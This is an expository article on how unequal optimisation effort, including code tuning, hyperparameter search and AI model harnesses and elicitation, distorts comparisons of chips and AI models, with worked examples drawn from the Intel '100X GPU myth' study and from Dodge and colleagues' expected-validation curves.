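# How unequal tuning and elicitation effort bias comparisons of hardware and of AI models

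## Systems, effort and what a comparison is meant to show

People compare computing systems by giving each one the same task and measuring how fast it finishes, how much energy it uses, what it costs or how many answers it gets right. The result depends both on what each system is capable of and on how much work somebody put into making it perform well. A program that an engineer has spent months tuning for one chip can run many times faster than a first draft of the same program on another chip. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can solve some problems only when it is given good instructions and tools. If one system has had more of this work than the other, the measured difference no longer shows how much the systems themselves differ. Computer engineers have long known about this problem, and it has recurred with AI models, whose scores people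 now use to decide what to buy and to judge safety.

### Four kinds of chip

Most computers run on a central processing unit, or CPU, which carries out a program as a sequence of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another part of the program. Because it can run almost any program, the CPU is the standard example of a general-purpose system, meaning hardware or software that people can program for many kinds of task. IBM's *What's the difference between AI accelerators and GPUs?* explains that engineers first designed the graphics processing unit, or GPU, to draw images. A GPU applies the same operation to many pieces of data at once, which also suits the arithmetic of AI models.

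A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose internal connections engineers can rearrange after manufacture, so the same chip can serve as a custom circuit for one application and later for another. An application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC, has a single function fixed at manufacture. According to IEEE's *Hardware Acceleration*, ASICs are the most energy-efficient of these options, but designing them is slow and expensive. An ASIC is the clearest example of a specialised system, one that serves a narrow class of tasks. The boundary is not sharp, since many recent GPUs contain circuits that only multiply small blocks of numbers for AI models.

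Specialisation saves energy largely by removing overhead. A CPU has to fetch and decode each instruction and load the data before it can do any arithmetic. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) puts the energy of a bare 32-bit addition at 63 femtojoules and that of a complete add instruction on an ARM processor at over 250 picojoules, about 4,000 times as much. A circuit that performs only one computation has no instructions to fetch. It can also save time, because it does in one step what takes a CPU dozens, and because the circuit for each step is small enough for thousands of copies to run in parallel on one chip.

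Dally and colleagues draw on Darwin, a chip design for aligning DNA sequences, which has 4,096 such units. Each unit completes in one clock cycle a step that takes about 37 cycles on an Intel Xeon CPU, and uses 26,000 times less energy. Even this comparison depends partly on programming effort. The accompanying count of CPU operations is for a program that doesn't use the processor's vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once, and the cycle count seems to be for the same program. Better code would narrow the gap, but vector instructions handle at most a few dozen numbers of this size at once, so they could not account for most of the 26,000-fold difference.

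The same article compares all four kinds of chip on recognising images with a neural network and on aligning DNA. Efficiency here means work done per joule of energy.

| Chip | Images recognised per joule | Million DNA alignment steps per joule |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| GPU | 70.6 | 256 |
| FPGA | 10.8 | 977 |
| ASIC | 150 | 16,279 |

The ranking of the chips depends on the task. GPUs have dedicated circuits for neural networks and come within about a factor of two of the ASIC on the image task. On the DNA task, they fall behind the FPGA. The "ASIC" row covers two different chips, one for each task, and neither can run the other's task.

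### Benchmarks and baselines

A benchmark is a standard test in which people run a known set of operations on different systems to compare them. SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, is a non-profit body of manufacturers, universities and researchers that has set such tests since 1988. In the overview of its 2026 CPU suite, SPEC says a good benchmark should give similar numbers when repeated, check that the answers are correct, and come with rules on what tuning testers may do. Tuning means adjusting code or settings to raise performance without changing the system under comparison. If a careless benchmark runs a loop a billion times and never prints the result, one compiler may appear a billion times faster than another, because compilers are allowed to skip work that doesn't affect the output.

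SPEC expresses its scores relative to a reference machine, an older Lenovo server, which took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays the board game Othello. Another system took 2,956 seconds, so it scored 12.7. The reference machine is only a unit of measurement, so a slower or faster one would not change the ratio between any two tested systems' scores.

A baseline is the existing system or method that a new one is compared with, and the new one's measured advantage depends heavily on how good the baseline is. Suppose a new chip is ten times faster than the baseline. If a programmer then halves the baseline's running time, the advantage falls to fivefold, although the new chip has not changed.

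### Harnesses and elicitation

A language model by itself only produces text. To repair a program or search a database, it needs surrounding software, called a harness or scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models on medical tasks, defines a harness *h* as three procedures that run in a loop. The first selects the instructions, tool descriptions and task history to show the model. The second acts on the model's response, for instance by running a tool, and updates the state of the task. The third decides whether to continue. When the loop ends, a scoring program gives the whole sequence of actions a score between 0 and 1. The score measures the model and harness together, a pair (*m*, *h*) that the study calls an agent.

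The harness can change the score a lot. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that one harness scored 19.1% in an earlier study with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full connection. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one harness and about 63% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of interactive games.

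Elicitation is the work of drawing out an AI model's best performance through prompts, tools, the harness, extra training (fine-tuning) or a larger compute budget. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It notes that the US standards agency NIST calls elicitation "performance optimisation", a phrase chip engineers would recognise. The guide warns that a test with too little elicitation misses abilities the model has, and that if elicitation is fitted too closely to the test questions, the score may not hold on new ones. To avoid the second problem, it recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another.

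### What counts as optimisation effort

Elicitation is one part of optimisation effort, which is the engineering time, search trials and compute that people spend to make a system perform well on a task.

*Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023), an exercise from an MIT course, illustrates how much rewriting code by hand can speed up a calculation. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 tables of numbers takes 21,042 seconds, nearly six hours, in Python. In C, a language closer to the machine, it takes 1,156 seconds. Reordering the program's nested loops so that it reads memory in a more convenient sequence cuts the time to 178 seconds, and switching on the compiler's optimisation options cuts it to 55. This final version is 385 times faster than the Python one, but it still reaches only 0.3% of the hardware's peak arithmetic rate. Someone who judged the chip's speed by the Python program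 would underestimate it by a factor of hundreds.

Programmers can go further and write code for one processor. Some software normally relies on such code so heavily that removing it changes what a benchmark measures. Tom's Hardware reports that SPEC considered two AI programs, llama.cpp and whisper.cpp, for its 2026 suite but left them out because versions restricted to portable code no longer behaved as the programs do in practice.

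Some of the effort behind a result was made by other people before the tester began. In Schardl's example, a few extra words on the command line produced a threefold gain by drawing on work already done by the people who wrote the compiler, the program that translates source code into a chip's own instructions. Libraries, collections of finished routines that a programmer can call in one line, also supply earlier work. This effort is easy to overlook because it isn't counted in the tester's own hours, and some systems benefit from more of it than others. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, ran SPEC's 2026 tests on Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips with the open-source LLVM compiler and remarked that some companies have better-optimised compilers of their own. Using one compiler for every chip removes one source of variation, but the compiler may still suit some chips better than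 others.

In machine learning, much of the work goes into hyperparameters, settings that researchers choose before training begins, such as how strongly a model adjusts itself after each error. Good values are hard to predict, so researchers pay for repeated training runs with different values and keep the best. Language models also require work on prompts and harnesses, and they can be given more compute at test time to reason for longer or try a problem several times. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science observes that more reasoning generally improves performance at a higher cost. The cost of longer reasoning or repeated attempts recurs with every task, whereas a better loop order has to be found only once.

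### Three questions behind "which is better?"

Someone who asks which of two systems is better may want to know which has the higher ceiling, the best performance it could reach on the task under stated limits. Ceilings are usually unknown, because it is hard to be sure that no better program or prompt exists. They may instead want to know which does better on a stated budget of working hours, money, search trials or tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). A buyer often wants to know how the two compare for an ordinary user, with the settings and software they come with.

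The answers can conflict. Suppose two laptops cost the same and have the same free program for converting home videos. Laptop A has a modest CPU and a strong graphics chip that the program ignores until the user installs extra software. Laptop B has a fast CPU and no graphics chip worth using. Suppose also that the ceilings are known, though nobody could know them in real life.

| Question | Laptop A, minutes per film | Laptop B, minutes per film | Which is faster |
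|---|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary user finds it | 40 | 20 | B, twice as fast |
| After one afternoon of tuning on each | 15 | 15 | Neither |
| With the best possible program for each | 4 | 12 | A, three times as fast |

If the maker of laptop A spends months tuning its own machine but runs laptop B straight from the box, it can advertise A as five times as fast, at 4 minutes against 20. This difference in effort between the two sides, or effort asymmetry, exaggerates A's advantage at the ceiling, which is really threefold, and suggests an advantage at a budget of one afternoon, where there is none. Effort asymmetry can also favor B. A reviewer who spends an afternoon tuning B and none tuning A will measure 15 minutes for B against 40 for A, and miss A's higher ceiling.

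A comparison for a buyer who will never open a settings menu should include some of the unequal tuning. If the video program runs well on B because its programmers had years of practice with CPUs like B's, the buyer benefits from that practice, and a figure that corrected for it would not describe anyone's experience. But the reviewer's own unequal effort, such as installing the extra software on A and leaving B alone, would bias this comparison too. The result may soon be out of date, since the next update could turn on A's graphics chip for everyone.

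The DNA figures from Dally and colleagues also show this. They wrote the alignment program for the GPU in one day and got about 25 times the CPU's efficiency. The FPGA version took two months of circuit design and tuning, and reached four times the GPU's efficiency. A laboratory with only a week would do better with the GPU, because its FPGA version would not be finished. The factor of four is weaker evidence about the hardware's ceilings than it looks, because the two versions received such unequal effort. The FPGA may well have the higher ceiling for this task, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

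Whoever sets an effort budget has to decide whether earlier work on the tools counts towards it, because an afternoon's work achieves more on a machine with mature tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a prompt that works badly on a given model reveals little about what that model could do with a suitable one. Two models given the same prompt may therefore have received very different amounts of elicitation.

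Evaluators of AI models have begun to separate the questions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do under strong elicitation, which require the strongest credible set-up, from controlled comparisons, which keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. It also advises evaluators that if a score is still rising as the budget grows, they should report it as performance at that budget, not as a ceiling. It is often unclear which question a published score answers. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that readers take the same number as a property of the model, a sign of progress on the benchmark, and a guide to the product they would deploy.

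### When there is more than one measure

The laptops cost the same, so only speed was left to compare. Usually price, energy or accuracy varies too, and there may be no single winner. One system is still plainly preferable if it Pareto-dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If higher numbers are better, *x* dominates *y* when *x*ᵢ ≥ *y*ᵢ for every measure *i* and *x*ⱼ > *y*ⱼ for at least one measure *j*. The Pareto front is the set of systems that no other available system dominates.

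Suppose a shop sells four computers for converting videos. W costs $500 and takes 20 minutes per film, X costs $800 and takes 12, Y costs $900 and takes 15, and Z costs $1,500 and takes 5. X dominates Y because it is both cheaper and faster. No computer dominates W, X or Z, so these three form the front, and the choice among them depends on how much the buyer would pay to save a few minutes. Similarly, neither the GPU nor the FPGA in the DNA example dominates the other if the measures are efficiency and development time, because the FPGA is more efficient and the GPU is much quicker to program.

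Every point on such a chart is a measurement that depends partly on someone's effort. If better software cut Y's time from 15 minutes to 10, Y would be faster than X and cheaper than Z, and would join the front without any change to the machine.

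## How unequal effort produces a false difference

A system's measured performance is its ceiling multiplied by the share of that ceiling it has reached so far, which is called its attained fraction. If *P* is measured performance, *C* the ceiling and *f* the attained fraction, then *P* = *C* × *f*. Dividing one system's performance by another's gives

*P*₁ / *P*₂ = (*C*₁ / *C*₂) × (*f*₁ / *f*₂)

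The first factor on the right is the real difference between the ceilings. The second is the effect of tuning, and it disappears only when both systems have reached the same fraction of their ceilings.

Suppose a new accelerator, a chip built to speed up one kind of computation, could do at most 1,000 calculations per second, and an ordinary processor could do at most 400. The accelerator's maximum speed is 2.5 times the processor's in every row below.

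| Accelerator reaches | Processor reaches | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (800) | 4% (16) | Accelerator 50 times as fast |
| 80% (800) | 80% (320) | Accelerator 2.5 times as fast |
| 20% (200) | 50% (200) | No difference |
| 8% (80) | 80% (320) | Processor 4 times as fast |

In the first row, tuning accounts for a factor of 20 out of the 50. The assumed attained fraction of 4% is plausible, because even the tuned version of Schardl's matrix program reached less than 1% of its machine's peak.

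Applying the formula to real systems requires a value for the ceiling. *A Metric for Performance Portability* (Pennycook, Sewall and Lee, 2016) describes using either the hardware's theoretical peak or the best performance anyone has observed on that machine. In its hypothetical example, a program takes 25 seconds on platform A and 5 seconds on platform E. It reaches 16% of theoretical peak on both, so the comparison looks fair by that standard. But 25 seconds is the best known time on A, while a better program takes 1 second on E. Based on the best observed performance, E's ceiling is 25 times A's, but the comparison shows only a factor of five.

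Neither the theoretical limit nor the best known result is a fully reliable ceiling. Pennycook and colleagues point out that a program can run a chip at its peak rate while doing unnecessary work. The best known result depends on past effort, so a mediocre program can count as 100% efficient on a chip that few people have tuned programs for. *Towards Portability at Scale* (2025), a study of a water-flow simulation on several kinds of hardware, uses only the theoretical limit because some of the machines had no highly optimised version of the simulation.

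### Equal effort can still mislead

An obvious remedy is to spend the same amount of work on each system. This equalises the attained fractions only if both systems respond to work at the same rate. A simple model of diminishing returns is

*P*(*e*) = *C*(1 − exp(−*e*/τ))

where *e* is weeks of work and τ sets how slowly the system responds. After τ weeks a system has reached 63% of its ceiling, and after 3τ weeks 95%.

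Suppose the first system has a ceiling of 90 and a τ of 2 weeks, and the second has a ceiling of 100 and a τ of 6 weeks.

| Weeks of work on each | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.9 | 28.3 |
| 12 | 89.8 | 86.5 |
| 24 | 90.0 | 98.2 |

After two weeks, the first system scores twice as high as the second, although its ceiling is lower. It leads until just before week 14. Someone with only two weeks to spend should choose the first system, but the two-week comparison ranks the ceilings in the wrong order. For the scores to reflect the ceilings, a tester would have to spend three times as long on the second system. Two weeks on the first and six on the second bring each to 63% of its ceiling, so the scores have the same 90:100 ratio as the ceilings. In practice, nobody knows τ beforehand.

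A tester who recorded progress each week would get some warning from the slopes of the curves. In week 12 the second system gains about 2.5 points and the first gains less than 0.2, so the tester would see that the second had more room to improve. Real tuning is less smooth than this. Reordering the loops in Schardl's program made it more than six times as fast in one step, so a system that has stopped improving may only need a similar change that nobody has thought of yet.

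### The best of many trials

Effort also raises scores through selection. Suppose two equally good machine-learning methods each score 80 on average across hyperparameter settings, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2 points. A researcher tries ten random settings of the first method and keeps the best result, but tries only one random setting of the second. The expected score is then about 83 for the first method and 80 for the second.

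If the scores follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve of elementary statistics, the expected maximum of *n* draws lies above the average by

*n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(*x*) d*x*

standard deviations, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *x* and Φ is the share of draws that fall below *x*. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral and computer code for evaluating it. Chen and Tyler (1999) found a good shortcut, Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/*n*)), which anyone can work out in a spreadsheet.

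| Trials | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The first ten trials bring most of the benefit, and the next ninety add less than one standard deviation. Even a small imbalance nearly decides the winner between equally good methods. If one method gets ten trials and the other gets one, each of the eleven trials is equally likely to score highest, so the method with ten trials wins ten times out of eleven.

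How much of this advantage is real depends on why the scores vary. If some hyperparameters suit the task better than others, the winning setting really is better, and the comparison is unfair because nobody searched as hard for the other method's best setting. If the scores vary by chance, for example because each training run starts from different random numbers, the gain is not real, and the method's score will tend to fall back to 80 when somebody trains it again. In most searches, the scores vary for both reasons. A method that is sensitive to its settings also gains more from the same number of trials, because the expected gain grows with the standard deviation of the scores. So giving two methods equal numbers of trials, or equal weeks of work, does not make the comparison fair.

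### Rankings that depend on the budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the expected best score for every budget up to the number of trials they ran, instead of only the best score they found. Let *V* be the score of one randomly chosen setting on validation data, the examples that researchers set aside for choosing between settings. The best of *n* scores is no higher than *v* only if all *n* of them are, which has probability P(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all of them are below *v* leaves the probability that the best score is exactly *v*. The expected best is therefore

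E[best of *n*] = Σ *v* × (P(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(*V* < *v*)ⁿ)

with the sum running over all possible scores *v*. In practice, researchers estimate the probabilities from trials they have already run. If they have *B* different scores in ascending order, the *i*-th score gets the weight (*i*/*B*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*B*)ⁿ.

Suppose four trials of a steady method scored 74, 76, 78 and 80, and four trials of a sensitive method scored 60, 70, 80 and 90.

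| Budget | Steady method, expected best | Sensitive method, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trial | 77.0 | 75.0 |
| 2 trials | 78.3 | 81.3 |
| 4 trials | 79.2 | 86.2 |

The steady method is better for someone who can run only one trial, and the sensitive method is better for someone who can run two or more. A paper that reported only the best scores, 80 and 90, would hide this dependence on the number of trials.

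Dodge and colleagues found such reversals with real methods. They ran 50 trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a convolutional neural network on grading the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy for budgets of fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network had higher expected accuracy for larger budgets. The comparison also depends on whether effort is measured in trials or in time. A training run took 39 seconds for the network on a GPU and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on a CPU, so 10 network trials took as long as 250 logistic regression trials.

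A second experiment measured the budget in time and compared three ways of representing words for a neural network. With less than two hours, GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers, worked best. With about six hours to a day, it was better to add ELMo, whose numbers for a word depend on the sentence around it, and leave ELMo unchanged during training. With ten days, it was better to train ELMo further on the task. An earlier study had concluded that it was better to leave ELMo unchanged, but this was true only for the middle range of budgets.

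The curves can also suggest how much tuning lies behind a published score. Dodge and colleagues retrained four models from the paper that introduced SciTail, a test of logical inference. Matching the published accuracy took an expected 2 trials for a simple word-overlap baseline and 20 for the model that the paper proposed, which suggests that the baselines were originally tuned less. The original researchers did not report how they tuned the models and may have done it by hand, so the trial counts only roughly represent their effort. More trials raised all four models well above their published scores and changed which one came first.

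These estimates are themselves too low on average for any budget above one, as *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves. The formula assumes that the same trial can be drawn more than once among the *n*, so the sensitive method gets only 86.2 at a budget of four, although the best of its four trials scored 90. The paper corrects this by averaging over sets of *n* different trials, which raises the sensitive method's score at a budget of two from 81.3 to 83.3. In the paper's simulations of two text classifiers with 25 trials each, the uncorrected estimate ranked the wrong one higher at budgets of 20 to 25.

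Too few trials can mislead even with a corrected estimate. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, took two samples of 25 trials from the same pair of classifiers. The classifier that is harder to tune eventually overtook the easier one in the first sample but never did in the second. They also worked out margins of error for the whole curve, and some differences are still clear after allowing for them. With 48 trials per model, for example, they found strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor, DeBERTa, at every budget.

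A comparison can be informative even when the tuning budgets were unequal. Dodge and colleagues observe that if a model with a small budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning of the winner would not change the result. If the model with the large budget wins, the cause could be the model, the budget or both. Their example is an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text, that other researchers had tuned for 1,500 rounds. If a new model with less tuning beats the LSTM, the difference in tuning can't explain the result, but if the new model loses, it might. However, a model that wins with the smaller budget may still have the lower ceiling. In the saturation example, the second system has the higher ceiling, but its score of 86.5 after twelve weeks is below the 87.3 that the first system reaches after seven.

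More recent work tries to estimate the ceiling on what tuning can achieve. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, argue that close to the best settings a model's error rises roughly with the square of the distance from them. Leaving aside random noise, the chance that a random trial has an error of at most *y* is then proportional to (*y* − α)^(γ/2), where α is the lowest possible error and γ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. Halving the gap between the best error found and α therefore takes about 2^(γ/2) times as many trials, or twice as many if γ is 2 and eight times as many if γ is 6. This is one reason why two methods respond to tuning at different rates. The predicted pattern fitted the results well in three tests of 1,024 training runs each. The estimated ceiling applies only to the range of settings searched,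 so someone with a new idea may still exceed it.

### Why the new system usually gets more work

In papers that introduce a new method, unequal effort mostly seems to favour that method. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) examines programs that clean up the raw data from a device for measuring chemical marks on DNA. For each pair of programs, it compares the paper that introduced the newer one with later papers whose authors had developed neither. The newer program won 18 of the 19 comparisons made by its own developers (94.7%) and 64.3% of the 77 later ones. Because the second figure is still above 50%, the newer programs probably were better on average, but by less than their developers' comparisons implied. The study covers one narrow field and counts wins without regard to their size, and its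 evaluator knew which papers came from the developers.

Expertise explains part of this without any dishonesty. People who have spent a year building a method know which settings matter and what a bad result looks like. Buchka and colleagues suggest that researchers look for a bug when their own method does badly, but accept the result when a competitor does badly. Each bug they fix raises the attained fraction only for their own method. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) mentions a simpler form of this, leaving the competing methods at their default settings.

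Incentives also favor the new method. A developer whose method trails the baseline has a reason to keep tuning the method. Once it leads, the developer can write a paper and has little reason to improve the baseline. Researchers expect journals to prefer methods that win, so comparisons in which the new method loses are less likely to be published. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* reports a survey in which papers often described their new method as better than existing ones and never as worse. Developers may also try several versions of a method and publish the one that did best, which is another instance of the best-of-*n* effect.

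Tools can add to the imbalance when a chip's makers supply a library hand-tuned for the exact task in the benchmark, while the processor they compare it with runs ordinary code. Specialised hardware also tends to need more work before it runs at all, as the FPGA version of Dally and colleagues' DNA aligner did.

Effort explains only part of the gap between the results developers report for their methods and the results others get later. Nießl and colleagues took two pairs of methods for analysing biological data and tested each method with the data, competitors and scoring from the other method's paper. Three of the four did worse than in their own papers, and the change of data made the largest difference. Part of the drop may come from overfitting, meaning that the developers had adjusted a method too closely to their own data, and part may come from using a method on a kind of problem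 it wasn't meant for. The team also admits that the original developers might have chosen better settings for the new data than it did. Four methods are too few to show how much each cause contributes in general.

One remedy is a neutral study, which *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* defines as one whose researchers have no favourite and, taken together, have about equal experience with every method. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* also allows studies in which the original developers take part and each method runs under the best conditions. Equal experience suits a reader who wants to know what a typical user will get, but like all equal-effort comparisons, it puts methods that take longer to master at a disadvantage. Involving the developers should bring every method closer to its best possible performance, provided that they all work equally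 hard.

### When the older system has the advantage

A baseline that people have used for decades can have received far more tuning than a new alternative, both in its compilers and libraries and in its users' knowledge of which settings work. Dodge and colleagues point out that past experience has narrowed the range of hyperparameters people need to search for popular models, often by an amount that nobody can measure. Ten trials within a well-chosen range can produce a better result than a hundred in a poor one.

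The same happens with software for AI chips. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) argues that engineers have put great effort into kernels, the routines that carry out a chip's basic operations, for benchmarks that were already five years old. Those benchmarks run faster each year, which makes it harder for researchers to try ideas that need different operations. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker argues that neural networks suffered from this. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but the CPUs of the time were badly suited to them, and neural networks gained wide acceptance only after researchers began to train them on GPUs.

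Her more recent example is the capsule network, an unusual design for recognising images. It runs reasonably well on CPUs and very badly on GPUs and other AI chips, which engineers have optimised for more common designs. The slowness comes partly from the hardware and partly from missing software. Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, generated custom kernels for the design's uncommon operations and made training 2.2 times as fast. Anyone who had timed a capsule network before then would have attributed that 2.2-fold difference to the design.

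Both kinds of asymmetry can occur in one comparison. The designers of a new chip may spend months tuning their own program and a day on the CPU version, but the CPU version benefits from a compiler that others have improved for decades. The extra tuning inflates the new chip's measured advantage, and the compiler reduces it. A reader cannot tell which effect is larger without some estimate of both attained fractions.

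## GPUs and other accelerators compared with ordinary processors

In the 2000s, programmers began to use GPUs for scientific and financial calculations as well as for graphics, and many published speedups of 10 to 1,000 times over CPUs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, tested whether the chips themselves differed by that much. They ran tuned versions of 14 kernels, such as sorting and matrix multiplication, on an Nvidia GTX280 GPU and an Intel Core i7-960 CPU. The GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average.

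For five of the calculations, they cite an earlier claim that can be set beside their own result.

| Calculation | GPU speedup claimed earlier | GPU speedup with both sides tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow (lattice Boltzmann method) | 114 | 5.0 |
| Option pricing by random simulation | 50 | 1.8 |
| Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector | 50 | 1.9 |
| Fast Fourier transform | 40 | 3.0 |
| Histogram | 40 | 1.7 |

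Tuning may not explain the whole difference between the columns, because the earlier studies used different chips. Lee and colleagues object, for example, to comparing a fast GPU with a CPU designed for mobile computers. But they also found that many studies had compared optimised GPU code with unoptimised CPU code, and that studies that carefully tuned both had reported gaps similar to their own.

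### What the tuning consisted of

The Core i7-960 has four cores, each with vector instructions that handle four numbers at once. A program that runs on one core and handles one number at a time therefore uses only one sixteenth of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Splitting the work into threads, separate streams of instructions that run on different cores, made most of the kernels three to four times as fast.

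The second technique was cache blocking. A cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data. When a program sweeps through a large data set repeatedly, the cache discards data before the program returns to them, so the program has to fetch them again from the slower main memory. With blocking, the program divides the data into pieces that fit in the cache and finishes its work on each piece before moving on. This made sorting and searching three to five times as fast.

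The team also rearranged data in memory. Vector instructions work best on numbers stored next to each other. If a program stores each fluid cell's temperature, pressure and speed together, the pressures are scattered, and the CPU has to collect them one by one. Collecting four numbers this way takes about 20 instructions in compiler-generated code and 13 in hand-written code. Storing all the pressures in one list and all the temperatures in another avoids this work. A change of this kind made the fluid-flow kernel 1.5 times as fast.

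These gains multiply, so a kernel that became 3.5 times as fast through threads, 3 times through vector instructions and 4 times through blocking would be 42 times as fast overall.

Lee and colleagues tuned the GPU code too. Coordinating threads across the whole GPU is slow because the program has to stop and the CPU has to restart it. In the histogram kernel, each thread therefore counts its own share of the data, and the kernel combines the counts at the end. Most of the kernels also keep data in the GPU's small on-chip memories to reduce traffic to its main memory.

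### What remained after tuning

The remaining differences in speed match the differences in hardware fairly closely. The fluid-flow kernel does little arithmetic on each number it reads, so memory bandwidth limits it on both chips. The GPU's memory can deliver 141 gigabytes per second and the CPU's 32, a ratio of 4.4, which is close to the measured speedup of 5.0. Tuning the arithmetic further would have made little difference on either chip.

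The GPU's largest speedup, about 15 times, was in detecting collisions between solid objects. The kernel for this task replaces a search for an object's furthest point with a lookup in a precomputed table. GPUs have special circuits for such lookups because games use them to apply textures to surfaces.

The CPU was faster on two kernels. It was 1.25 times as fast at sorting, partly because of its larger caches. The kernel sorts 32-bit numbers a few bits at a time. The CPU has room to handle 8 bits per pass and the GPU only 4, so the GPU needs eight passes instead of four. The CPU was also about twice as fast at a physics calculation in which all threads must wait for one another after each small batch of work. That wait takes roughly ten times as long on the GPU.

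Because the results vary so much, the average depends on how it is computed. The published figure of 2.5 matches the geometric mean of the 14 ratios, the usual choice for averaging ratios, while the ordinary average is 3.6. The results also depend on input size. The CPU was twice as fast as the GPU when searching an index small enough to fit in the CPU's cache, but the GPU was 1.8 times as fast as the CPU with a larger index. The average includes only the result for the larger index.

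### Objections to the Intel study

All the authors worked for Intel, which makes the CPU, so they had an obvious reason to tune it harder. Feldman (2010), in *GPU Computing II*, reports that Andy Keane of Nvidia doubted that they had optimised the GPU code properly, or at all. Four of the kernels allow a partial check because the team ran GPU code written by others, including three programs that Nvidia had published for dense matrix multiplication, Fourier transforms and option pricing. The GPU's advantage on these four kernels has a geometric mean of 2.5, the same as for the full set. For the other ten, readers have to rely on the team's statement that its results at least matched the best published ones. The team also left out the time needed to copy data to and from the GPU, which favours the GPU.

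The GPU was also two years old when the paper appeared. In *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, the blogger mrb estimated that a newer AMD GPU would be 10.9 times as fast as the CPU. This figure is the paper's average speedup of 2.5 multiplied by 4.37, the ratio of the two GPUs' peak arithmetic rates. But a higher arithmetic rate does little to speed up a kernel that waits on memory or on other threads, so the estimate is probably too high, and even 10.9 is far below 100. The blogger also objected that the study ignores price, which matters to a buyer but doesn't affect the measured speeds.

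mrb also objects to the theoretical peak that Lee and colleagues mostly use for the GPU, 311 billion operations per second. It leaves out the GPU's ability to multiply and add in one step, although their CPU figure counts multiplications and additions together. The matching GPU figure is 622 billion. Using it lowers the GPU's share of peak but doesn't change the measured speedups. In matrix multiplication, the CPU reached 92% of its peak and the GPU reached 58% of the corrected one. If both had reached their peaks, the GPU would have been 6.1 times as fast as the CPU instead of 3.9 times. Lee and colleagues attribute the GPU's shortfall to the hardware, because the GPU can't sustain its full arithmetic rate while reading its on-chip memory. If they are right, better code would not have recovered most of the shortfall.

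The choice of kernels does not look biased against GPUs, because they came from existing collections of tasks that split into many independent pieces, which suits a GPU. The average depends somewhat on one result, and would fall to 2.2 without collision detection.

Keane also listed ten real programs whose users had recorded speedups of 100 times or more. The list is consistent with the Intel results. The speedup is real for a user who replaces slow CPU code with fast GPU code, but it combines the effects of changing the chip and changing the code. Some of the ten programs may also suit GPUs unusually well.

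Feldman describes a second study from the same year, *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*, by Richard Vuduc and four colleagues at Georgia Tech. They tuned three scientific calculations that use memory in partly irregular patterns, and found that one GPU performed about as well as one or two quad-core CPUs. A high-end GPU drew nearly as much power as two high-end CPUs, so its advantage per watt almost disappeared. The researchers did not work for a chip maker, but Intel and American public agencies were among their funders. Like Intel, they used GPUs from before Nvidia's Fermi generation, and they acknowledged that newer ones might have done much better.

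### Weeks of work against hours

Two IBM reports on the same program eventually included a Fermi GPU and recorded roughly how much work each version of the program took. The program compares a photograph with 62,500 shifted copies of itself, for research on how natural scenes relate to the visual system. In *Believe it or Not! Multi-core CPUs Can Match GPU Performance*, Bordawekar, Bondhugula and Rao (April 2010) measured run times of 1.75 seconds on an Nvidia GTX 285, 1.82 seconds on two Intel Xeon CPUs and 1.02 seconds on IBM's Power7 CPU.

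By August, Bordawekar, Bondhugula and Rao had rewritten the GPU version for a Fermi chip, and the ranking changed. In *Can CPUs Match GPUs on Performance with Productivity?* (2010), the GPU takes 0.465 seconds, one Power7 takes 1.0 seconds and one newer Xeon takes 3.49 seconds, so the GPU is 2.2 times as fast as the Power7 and 7.5 times as fast as the Xeon. The team spent several weeks optimising the GPU code and a few hours on the CPU versions, although the report's abstract puts the GPU work at several days.

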